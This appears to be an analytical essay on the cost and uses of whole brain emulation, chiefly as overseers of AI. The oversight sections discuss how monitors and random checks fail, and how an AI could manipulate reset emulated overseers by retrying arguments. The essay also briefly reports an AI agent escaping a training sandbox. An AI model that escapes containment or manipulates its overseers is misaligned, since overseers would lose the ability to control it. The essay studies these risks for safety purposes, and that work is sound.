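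With 44 million H100-equivalents, the world could run this many emulations:

| H100s per emulation | With 1% of the world's AI computing | With all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (aggressive pruning) | 44 | 4,400 |
| 20,000 (moderate pruning) | 22 | 2,200 |
| 44,000 (no pruning) | 10 | 1,000 |
| 55,000 (no pruning, cautious precision) | 8 | 800 |

Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform, but the number of emulations a chip can hold depends on its memory. A Blackwell Ultra has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but only about 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. A stock consisting entirely of Blackwell Ultras would therefore hold nearly 50% more emulations than the table shows.

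The location of the world's chips reduces the number of emulations they could run, because each emulation needs all its chips in one place, with fast links between them. The giant data centres average about 200,000 H100-equivalents each, enough for ten emulations with moderate pruning or four without. Many of the world's other chips are in smaller sites, some of which couldn't run even one emulation.

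If sales keep growing at the same rate, the stock will reach about 135 million by the end of 2027, and 1% of it would run 68 emulations with moderate pruning. Chips are also improving in ways this count leaves out. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its 8-bit computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which also limit emulations.

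Even so, these numbers are far smaller than those Hanson has in mind. A billion emulations at 20,000 chips each would need 450,000 times the current stock of chips.

### When an emulation would cost as much as a worker

Hardware will get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that rate, the price would take about 19 years, or 7.6 halvings, to fall from $40,000 an hour to $200.

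The table gives the year in which an hour of emulated thought would cost $200, starting from December 2026. It assumes that the emulation runs at human speed and that the worker's wage stays the same.

| How fast the price falls | Starting at $40,000 | Starting at $88,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 5 years | 2065 | 2070 |
| Halves every 2.5 years | 2046 | 2048 |
| Halves every year | 2034 | 2035 |
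| Falls 13-fold a year | 2029 | 2029 |

Starting from the memo's $8,000 and halving every 2.5 years, the price would reach $200 in 2040.

The 2.5-year rate may be too optimistic for emulations, because it measures arithmetic and not memory. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, which sold for $5,700. But the price per gigabyte of memory rose from $356 for the 16-gigabyte P100 to $425 for the 80-gigabyte H100 in 2022.

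Newer chips have probably reversed this, since a Blackwell Ultra costs less per gigabyte of memory than an H100 unless it sells for more than $122,000. Still, fast memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. Engineers might save money by building emulation machines with more memory and less arithmetic capacity.

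Nobody can run a human emulation yet, so the starting cost depends on when the first one arrives. Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s, about when the middle row of the table reaches $200. If emulation arrives then or later, it may cost no more than a human worker from the start. The $40,000 price matters most if AGI arrives soon and emulation follows within a few years.

### Why AI gets cheaper faster

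Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less.

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary widely with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder one. It also cites an earlier Epoch AI range of 10- to 1,000-fold for token prices.

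If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it improves only 1.3-fold a year. The rest of a 13-fold annual fall in the cost of a fixed AI task, about tenfold a year, has to come from developers training smaller models to do what only larger ones could do before, storing each conversation in less memory, and using less precise numbers. Reducing precision can help little further, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. If both trends held for three years, a fixed AI task would become about 2,200 times cheaper and an emulation 2.3 times cheaper.

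Emulation software can improve too. But memory determines the number of chips, so to use fewer chips, engineers would have to store fewer synapses or use fewer bytes for each, and still end up with the same person. An AI developer can replace a model with any other that gets the same score, and most of the savings in AI come from doing this.

The 13-fold figure is an imperfect guide to the price of work. It tracks the price of reaching a fixed score, but customers tend to move to newer and more expensive models, so their bills may not fall. Models can also improve on a benchmark without improving as much at the jobs it represents. No trend this steep can last for decades, but the gap with emulations would widen as long as the price of AI kept falling faster than the price of hardware.

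### Distilling an emulation into a smaller network

Distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate a large one, might let emulations share in those savings. Engineers would train an ordinary neural network to respond as the emulation does.

Distillation could make emulations far cheaper. Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's abilities is 10^15 FLOP/s, about what a single H100 can do with the dense arithmetic that neural networks use. A distilled person who fitted on one chip would cost $2 an hour to run. However, that estimate isn't for reproducing a particular person, and the memo found no useful way to predict how far distillation could shrink an emulation.

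If engineers record only what the emulation says as training data, they get about three tokens a second, or 10,800 an hour. At $40,000 an hour, each token costs about $3.70. Talking for 16 hours a day, the emulation would produce about 63 million tokens in a year, while developers train large language models on trillions. The engineers would therefore have to start from an existing language model and adjust it to sound like the person.

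The distilled model would resemble the model trained on someone's diary, but it would learn from a much larger record. Its advantage is that engineers could question the emulation about anything, including a childhood event it had never mentioned, and could return it to the same saved state to ask in a different way. The distilled model would still have to guess in situations that nobody thought to cover.

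Recordings of the emulation's internal activity would contain far more information than recordings of its behaviour. With 86 billion neurons each firing about once a second, the emulation would produce about 86 billion spikes per second. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, engineers could train a separate network to reproduce the signals of each one, which should be fast and fairly cheap, according to the memo. If it doesn't, they may have only behaviour to train on.

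Behaviour is harder to distil over longer periods. According to the memo, engineers could probably distil a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but it is much less certain that they could distil how someone's beliefs and memories develop over months. The network may need examples of an emulation living through those months. At three times human speed, a subjective year takes four months and costs about $117 million. A thousand copies could live through different years at the same time, for about $117 billion.

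The distilled network would also need its own way of learning. If its weights were fixed, it would have to rely on notes, much as a frozen emulation would. If its weights changed with experience, the changes would have to lead it to the same beliefs the person would have formed. Engineers could check this only by running the full emulation alongside it for as long as they wanted the match to last.

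Even a very good distilled model would be a simulation rather than an emulation. This might not matter for answering letters, but it would be a weakness on problems the person had never faced.

### Replacing parts of the brain

Engineers could keep more of the original by replacing one region at a time. They would record every signal entering and leaving a region such as the early visual areas, which nobody can do in a living brain. They would then train a simpler model to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and use it to replace that region in a copy of the emulation.

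Testing an altered emulation would be easier than testing a biological patient, because engineers could start the altered copy and an unaltered one from the same saved state. Any two copies would diverge, so engineers would need many pairs to find out whether the new part made them diverge faster or in a particular direction.

Replacing the cerebellum would remove most of an emulation's neuron arithmetic but hardly any of its memory. The cerebellum holds nearly 80% of the brain's neurons, but most of those are granule cells, which receive only about four inputs each, so it has only a few per cent of the brain's synapses.

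The cortex has most of the brain's synapses. If simple models could replace regions with a quarter of the total, an unpruned emulation would still need about 33,000 chips instead of 44,000. To cut the cost from $40,000 an hour to $200 by this method alone, engineers would have to eliminate 99.5% of the memory, which would leave little of the original brain.

Brain regions also have functions beyond those they are named for. People use visual areas to imagine and remember as well as to see, and a radiologist's skill at reading scans probably depends partly on synapses there. A substitute for this tissue, trained on a month of recordings, might provide normal vision but lack that skill, or fail to learn as the original would have.

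Another idea is to remove drives that an office worker doesn't seem to need, such as hunger or romantic love. This would save almost no computation, because the deep brain regions that produce many of these drives are small. It could also weaken loyalty to colleagues or interest in a problem, if the circuits behind affection for a partner support those too.

### Enlarging or tuning the brain

Engineers might enhance emulations to make each hour of their work more valuable instead of cheaper, for example by adding neurons to the cortex, speeding up learning or removing the effects of fatigue.

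An enhanced emulation that cost $40,000 an hour would have to do 200 hours' worth of a $200-an-hour worker's work in one hour to justify its price. Changes that keep someone within the normal human range would fall far short of that, and an owner could get most of their benefit by scanning a more talented person instead. Extra neurons would also need extra memory, and doubling the number of synapses would roughly double the price.

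Nobody knows which changes to an emulation would help, so researchers would have to find out by trial and error. Added neurons would have learned nothing yet, so the emulation might need years of subjective time to make use of them, as a child does. Testing a thousand variants for a week each would cost $6.7 billion, and a week might be too short to reveal a slow decline.

According to the memo, little of the original person would probably survive a large increase in intelligence. Drugs and small genetic differences already alter personality and thinking, and making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger change. Engineers might also find the effects harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI system, whose structure they chose. An enhanced emulation could be valuable and still be a poor guide to what the original person would have thought or wanted.

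An emulated person could instead use AI as a tool, without changes to the brain. But a biological worker paid $200 an hour can use the same tools.

### The person who generates the data

Distilling or enhancing an emulation means putting someone through a great deal of experience to produce recordings. A thousand copies that each lived for a year would have a thousand years of life between them, and the owner would probably delete most of the copies afterwards. This is a serious moral problem if emulations are conscious, and the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought it very likely that conscious emulations are possible in principle.

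Training on spikes might require only hours of experience, while training on behaviour could require many lifetimes. Trials of enhancements could be the worst, because most changes would probably harm the copy, as Shulman warns, and some copies might suffer without being able to tell anyone.

Someone could consent to all this before being scanned, but that would be only a partial safeguard, because they couldn't know what a particular alteration would feel like, and the copy would have to live with it. Letting any copy stop when it wished would be an obvious protection.

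Letting copies leave whenever things get bad would conflict with the aim of copying the person faithfully. To respond to grief, fear or exhaustion as the person would, a distilled model has to learn from examples of the person in those states. If copies can leave at those times, the recordings will have gaps.

### Hanson's economy and the case against it

Hanson expects emulations to become the basis of a new economy. He argues that once factories could turn out workers as fast as they make computers, the economy might double every month or so. With wages close to the cost of hardware, most biological people would have to live on investments instead of work.

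The sceptical memo, by contrast, predicts that purpose-built AI will do almost any intellectual task better and more cheaply than an emulated human, even a distilled one. Emulations would then be worth running only where someone specifically needs a human, as some proposals for overseeing AI assume.

The two sides disagree more about AI than about emulations. In Hanson's scenario, AI is still far from human ability when emulations arrive, so most jobs are open to emulations. The memo assumes that AGI comes first and keeps improving. The evidence favours the memo's assumption. According to Bogaart and colleagues, AI models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen faster since late 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored above that faster trend.

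They also make different assumptions about price. Hanson's economy couldn't get started at the 2026 price of $40,000 an hour, but his scenario doesn't depend on that price. If the price halved every 2.5 years until 2064, the median arrival date in Sandberg's model, an hour of emulated thought would cost about $1.40, far less than any skilled wage. AI would have had nearly four more decades to improve by then, and would run on the same cheap chips.

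The memo gives several reasons to doubt that the human brain is a good design for intellectual work on a computer. Evolution was limited to slow nerve fibres and whatever learning rules chemistry allowed. Much of the brain handles movement, the senses and the body. It also has far too many synapses for a person's experience to determine all their strengths. An emulation has to reproduce all of this, including the parts that exist only because neurons are slow.

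In Hanson's favour, the brain is the only system known to have the full range of human abilities, and it learns from far less data than AI models do. An emulation would keep these advantages but lose the brain's energy efficiency. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while 20,000 busy chips and their data centre could draw 40 megawatts.

Emulations have an economic disadvantage compared with biological workers. If AI were better at every job, people might still find work, because chips would be scarce and their owners would use them for the most valuable tasks. A biological brain can't run AI, so employing a person doesn't reduce the amount of AI work done. But an emulation runs on chips that could run AI instead, so the chips' owner would keep running it only if it earned more than the thousands of AI instances that could replace it.

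Hanson's economy therefore requires many valuable jobs that emulated humans can do but AI can't do at any reasonable price. Such jobs might exist if AI progress stalled, or if governments restricted AI but allowed emulation. A few scarce experts might also be worth copying to work on problems that AI kept failing to solve. According to the memo, AI is unlikely to stall at a level just high enough to make emulation possible but too low to compete with it.

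Schons sees a use for emulations in research, where they wouldn't need to earn a wage. In mental health research, for example, scientists could try some experiments on an emulated brain before trying them on living patients. They could also use emulations to study how firing neurons give rise to personality. AI couldn't replace an emulation in this work, because the brain would be the object of study. A laboratory might need only a few hundred hours of emulation a year, which at $40,000 an hour would cost about as much as other large scientific instruments.

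## Emulated humans as trusted overseers of AI

Even at their high price, emulations might be worth running for jobs that need a human mind. Advocates most often propose using them to keep AI under control. Developers who can't be sure that a powerful AI system shares human aims have a reason not to rely only on other AI systems to check it. A copied person would at least start with human values.

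### Why trust an emulated person?

Advocates have made this argument since at least 2010. They point out that developers could build AI with almost any aims, and that in a race they would be tempted to sacrifice safety for speed. Developers of emulations would have less opportunity to do this, because a brain model that thinks as well as the original person should also have similar motives.

Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* gives a detailed version of this argument, developed with Carl Shulman. Human minds are relatively familiar, so governments could prepare rules for emulations before the technology arrived. A project could test someone repeatedly from the same saved state, then put copies in narrow roles where their behaviour was predictable. Fast emulations could also get more safety work done before rivals caught up. The United States had the atomic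 bomb four years before anyone else. If the leading project had a similar lead and its emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would experience 4,000 years in which to work on safety.

On 20,000 current chips, an emulation would run at one to three times human speed at most, so a four-year lead would give it only 4 to 12 years of subjective time. Salamon adds that emulations would speed up along with their computers, so the AI programs they were studying wouldn't seem to them to get faster. This argument holds for gains from better chips, but most of the recent fall in AI's cost has come from better models and software, which wouldn't speed up an emulation.

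Other advocates expect indirect benefits. Developers could consult a trusted person at many more points while training and using an AI system. Emulated people would also fear being copied onto a private server and forced to work there, so they would push for close policing of large computers. That policing would make it harder for a rogue AI to hide.

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the host proposes uploading researchers rather than inspectors. The host compares this to OpenAI's earlier plan to automate safety research, but sees more reason to trust an upload's values than a language model's. Davidad's stated aim was only to find a workable plan for uploading people.

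The argument for trusting emulated humans applies only to true emulations. In the same discussion, Lisa Thiergart worries that a large neural network trained to predict brain activity might match a person's inputs and outputs but work differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in new situations. Davidad agrees. Engineers can deduce what a model will do if it is built from the brain's physical causes, while a trained imitation has to generalise from examples. Distillation is the most promising way to make emulated people cheap, but it produces a trained imitation, so it would remove much of the reason for trusting them.

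### Fifty emulations at five times human speed

Suppose a project runs 50 emulations at five times human speed. If they keep ordinary working hours in subjective time, they do the work of 250 people. If they worked 12 hours in every subjective 24, with no weekends, they would do the work of 525 people on 40-hour weeks. If the project kept restarting them from a rested state, they could work around the clock and do the work of 1,050 people, but they would forget each shift.

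Reaching that speed would take roughly 33,000 to 100,000 H100s per emulation, even with moderate pruning. The whole team would need 1.7 to 5 million H100s, or 4 to 11% of the world's AI chips. That would cost $29 billion to $88 billion a year. By comparison, hiring 250 people at $200 an hour costs about $100 million a year.

The team would also be unable to read all of the AIs' output. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours while working on the fluid-flow problem. A person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour, so reading everything once would take 6.5 million hours. If the 50 emulations worked non-stop for those 88 hours, they would have 22,000 subjective hours between them, enough to read about 0.3% of the output. Checking difficult mathematics would take much longer than reading it.

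Random checks could still catch frequent misconduct. If 1,000 harmful actions were scattered through the output, and the emulations could recognise each one they read, they would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If there were only one harmful action, their chance of finding it would be about 1 in 300.

AI monitors could narrow the search by flagging suspicious passages. If they flagged one token in a thousand, the emulations could read everything flagged in 26 hours. But 250 biological people could read the same text in a little over three working days, and both teams would miss whatever the monitors missed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly argues that adding emulations to an oversight body would do little to increase its legitimacy with the public when biological people with AI tools could do the same work.

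Emulations would have an advantage where an AI system must wait for permission to act, because they could make a decision in 12 minutes that would take a human an hour. A project that needed secrecy could also vet a few people very thoroughly instead of vetting 250. These advantages might justify using a handful of emulations for exceptional decisions, but would hardly justify spending tens of billions of dollars a year on routine checking.

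Researchers might need only one or a few emulations to study human values, rather than a whole workforce. They could observe how the emulated person formed judgements and use the results to design AI. The sceptical memo counters that language models already contain a rich picture of human values, and that researchers can interview living people instead of killing someone to emulate them. One person's values may also be unrepresentative. An emulation would be most useful for learning what someone would conclude after years of reflection, but that is also the hardest behaviour to reproduce and check.

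### Could the overseer's judgement be damaged?

Small errors in an emulation's learning rules could change its personality, and people might rely on its judgement without noticing the change. Sandberg replies in the discussion of davidad's plan that people know roughly how human minds work and can recognise the signs when something is seriously wrong. The important question is whether the emulation is really human-like or only "humanish", meaning it behaves similarly but works differently. Sandberg expects researchers to settle this by testing whether its responses have the same causes as those of a biological brain.

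This reply works best for obvious faults. An emulation that had become slightly too trusting could hold a normal conversation and still be a bad judge of an AI system. One safeguard would be to have the person judge several hundred test cases before the scan, then regularly give the emulation similar cases.

### Power, isolation and copying

According to the memo, even a perfect emulation might not stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. It might have great power over AI development, few people to talk to at its own speed and many copies of itself. Shulman recognises that closely coordinated groups of copies could override human values, though they might also help solve global coordination problems.

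Advocates would reset copies before they changed much and divide authority among several people. Suppose 5% of carefully vetted people would abuse the role. If every overseer is a copy of one person, there is a 5% chance that all of them would abuse it. If decisions need a majority of five overseers copied from different people, the chance that at least three would abuse it is about 0.1%, assuming their failures are independent. Living under the same pressures would make their failures less independent, but even partial independence would help. Using different people would also reduce shared blind spots.

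Resetting an emulated person to the same saved state also creates a weakness, because an AI system could try a different argument each time and the person would never remember the earlier attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. The project would have to keep records outside the emulation and have someone else look for patterns in them.

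### Which mind is easier to inspect?

Researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and by the time emulations exist, developers will have put much more work into designing and testing AI. The memo gives both as reasons not to trust emulations more than AI. An emulation's owner could record every neural spike but would still need to know what the spikes meant.

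The best reply is that people usually judge one another by a record built over decades, not by looking at neurons, and an emulated colleague would bring such a record. Access to an AI system's internals also hasn't made it safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. A human record is therefore useful evidence, but it comes from a life with one body, at one speed, among equals, so it is a weaker guide to how the person would act as an overseer.

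### The scan and the volunteer

Scanning destroys the brain, so a trusted expert would have to die to become an overseer. To avoid killing healthy volunteers, the project could ask people who were already dying or who had arranged to have their brains preserved after death. But few people would be willing, widely trusted experts with undamaged brains, and a panel of five different people would need five of them. If a scan missed something important, nobody could repeat it.

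### Who controls the hardware?

Whoever owns the computers could pause an emulated overseer, feed it false information or replace it with an earlier copy that had not yet raised an objection. Unlike a biological inspector, an emulation on a company's servers could leave or call a lawyer only if the company let it. This dependence is a serious defect in an overseer of that company's AI.

Splitting control of an emulated overseer among several governments would help, since each could hold a copy and compare its decisions with the others'. No organisation would be able to change the software alone. These protections depend on computer security, because a thief who stole a copy could test ways of deceiving it, then use the best one on the original. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour publishing emulation technology openly. They conclude that openness would make emulation safer if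 computers can be kept secure, but more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

Strong control would also wrong the overseer if it were conscious. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) examines the wider conflict between making digital minds safe and treating them well. The conflict is especially severe for an emulated person. Confinement, staged tests and resets would make the overseer more reliable, but imposing them on a biological inspector would be a crime. Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent such a system.

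### The need for a slowdown

If AI development continues at full speed, emulations will probably arrive after the decisions they are supposed to influence. They would matter most if governments or companies paused advances in AI capabilities long enough to build them.

Suppose a pause is equally likely to collapse in any month. If it lasts L years on average and an emulation takes T years to build, the chance that the pause lasts long enough is e^(−T/L):

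| Time to build an emulation | Average pause of 1 year | Average pause of 5 years | Average pause of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | 82% | 95% |
| 3 years | 5% | 55% | 86% |
| 22 years | Almost 0 | 1% | 33% |

A build time of one year assumes that AGI already exists and does most of the research. Twenty-two years is roughly Schons's optimistic forecast. An early pause would stop AI before it could do much to speed up brain research, so the pause would have to last for decades.

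A later pause has a different problem because AI systems would help build their own overseers. If people didn't trust those systems, they would have to check that the scan, the software and the learning rules contained no hidden changes. Salamon raises the possibility of using a partially controlled AGI to create emulations, which would then help build more advanced AI. That could work if checking the AI's contribution to brain research were easier than checking the AI itself.

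In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a late pause than an early one. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for industry-wide limits on AI, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

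Their proposal would require developers to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and fast emulated overseers might count as progress in both. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

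Even with enforcement, the limits might not last long enough for emulation to be developed. Companies would want to pass each limit as soon as possible, so they would choose the quickest safeguards that satisfied the rules. Emulations would be needed only if AI monitors and human inspectors remained inadequate for years while every major developer still respected the limit.

### What early funding would buy

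The memo estimates how much $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, starting with the time it would save. If AGI is five years away, it estimates that the field will spend another $250 million by then and shorten the later work by about a month. An extra $100 million would be nearly 30% of the total, so the memo credits it with saving 0.3 months. The result stays between 0.1 and 0.3 months for AGI dates from 3 to 20 years away, because a later date gives the field more time to make progress but makes the $100 million a smaller share of the spending.

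Arriving sooner helps only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. If the pause has a chance h of collapsing each month, the emulations take T months to build and the funding saves Δ months, the chance that the funding makes the difference is about hΔe^(−hT). This is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With 0.3 months saved and a 12-month build, the maximum is 0.9%. The memo uses 0.3%, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, and multiplies it by three more guesses:

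| Input | Guess |
|---|---|
| Chance that the time saved makes the difference | 0.3% |
| Chance that emulations are useful for safety | 10% |
| Chance that politics permits a pause, if they are useful | 10% |
| Reduction in risk from having them before the pause ends | 10 percentage points |
| Result | 0.0003 percentage points |

The result is a reduction of three in a million in the chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the spending would save an expected 24,000 lives, at about $4,200 each. This would be cheap for a health programme, so the memo's conclusion that the spending is probably not worthwhile depends on there being better ways to reduce AI risk. It also depends on the amount spent: by the memo's estimates, $10 million would do five times as much good per dollar as $100 million, and $1 billion only a sixth as much.

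The inputs multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the result. OpenAI's proposal is a reason to raise the 10% chance of a pause, but even 20% would bring the reduction only to six in a million. The time saved could change the result more. The memo assumes that early researchers can't make much progress on the rules of learning, the slowest step. If they could, and $100 million saved three months, the benefit would be ten times larger.

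The calculation also assumes that AGI will be available to redo most of the early work, which wouldn't be true in an early pause. If the build took 22 years and the money shortened it by one year (an illustrative figure), the best-case chance of the money making the difference would be 1.7% instead of 0.9%. But for that, the pause would have to last 22 years on average, which governments are much less likely to manage than a one-year pause.

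The estimate leaves out the possible harm from bringing AGI forward. The memo's separate central guess is that the same $100 million would bring it forward by about 18 hours. If an extra year of preparation before AGI would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.15 percentage points, losing those 18 hours would outweigh the whole benefit. Many people worried enough about AI to fund emulation would probably expect a year to reduce the risk by more than that.

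*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished emulation would be very helpful but objects to the partial progress that would come first. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a discussion in which Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research may not help AI much. One possible reason is that copying a brain does not necessarily reveal the algorithms it uses. If they are right, the harm could be near zero, and the small benefit would remain.

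A funder could reduce the risk by paying only for brain mapping, which probably reveals less about how brains learn. But according to the memo, mapping will probably run in parallel with the slower work on learning rules, so faster mapping might not make emulations arrive sooner.
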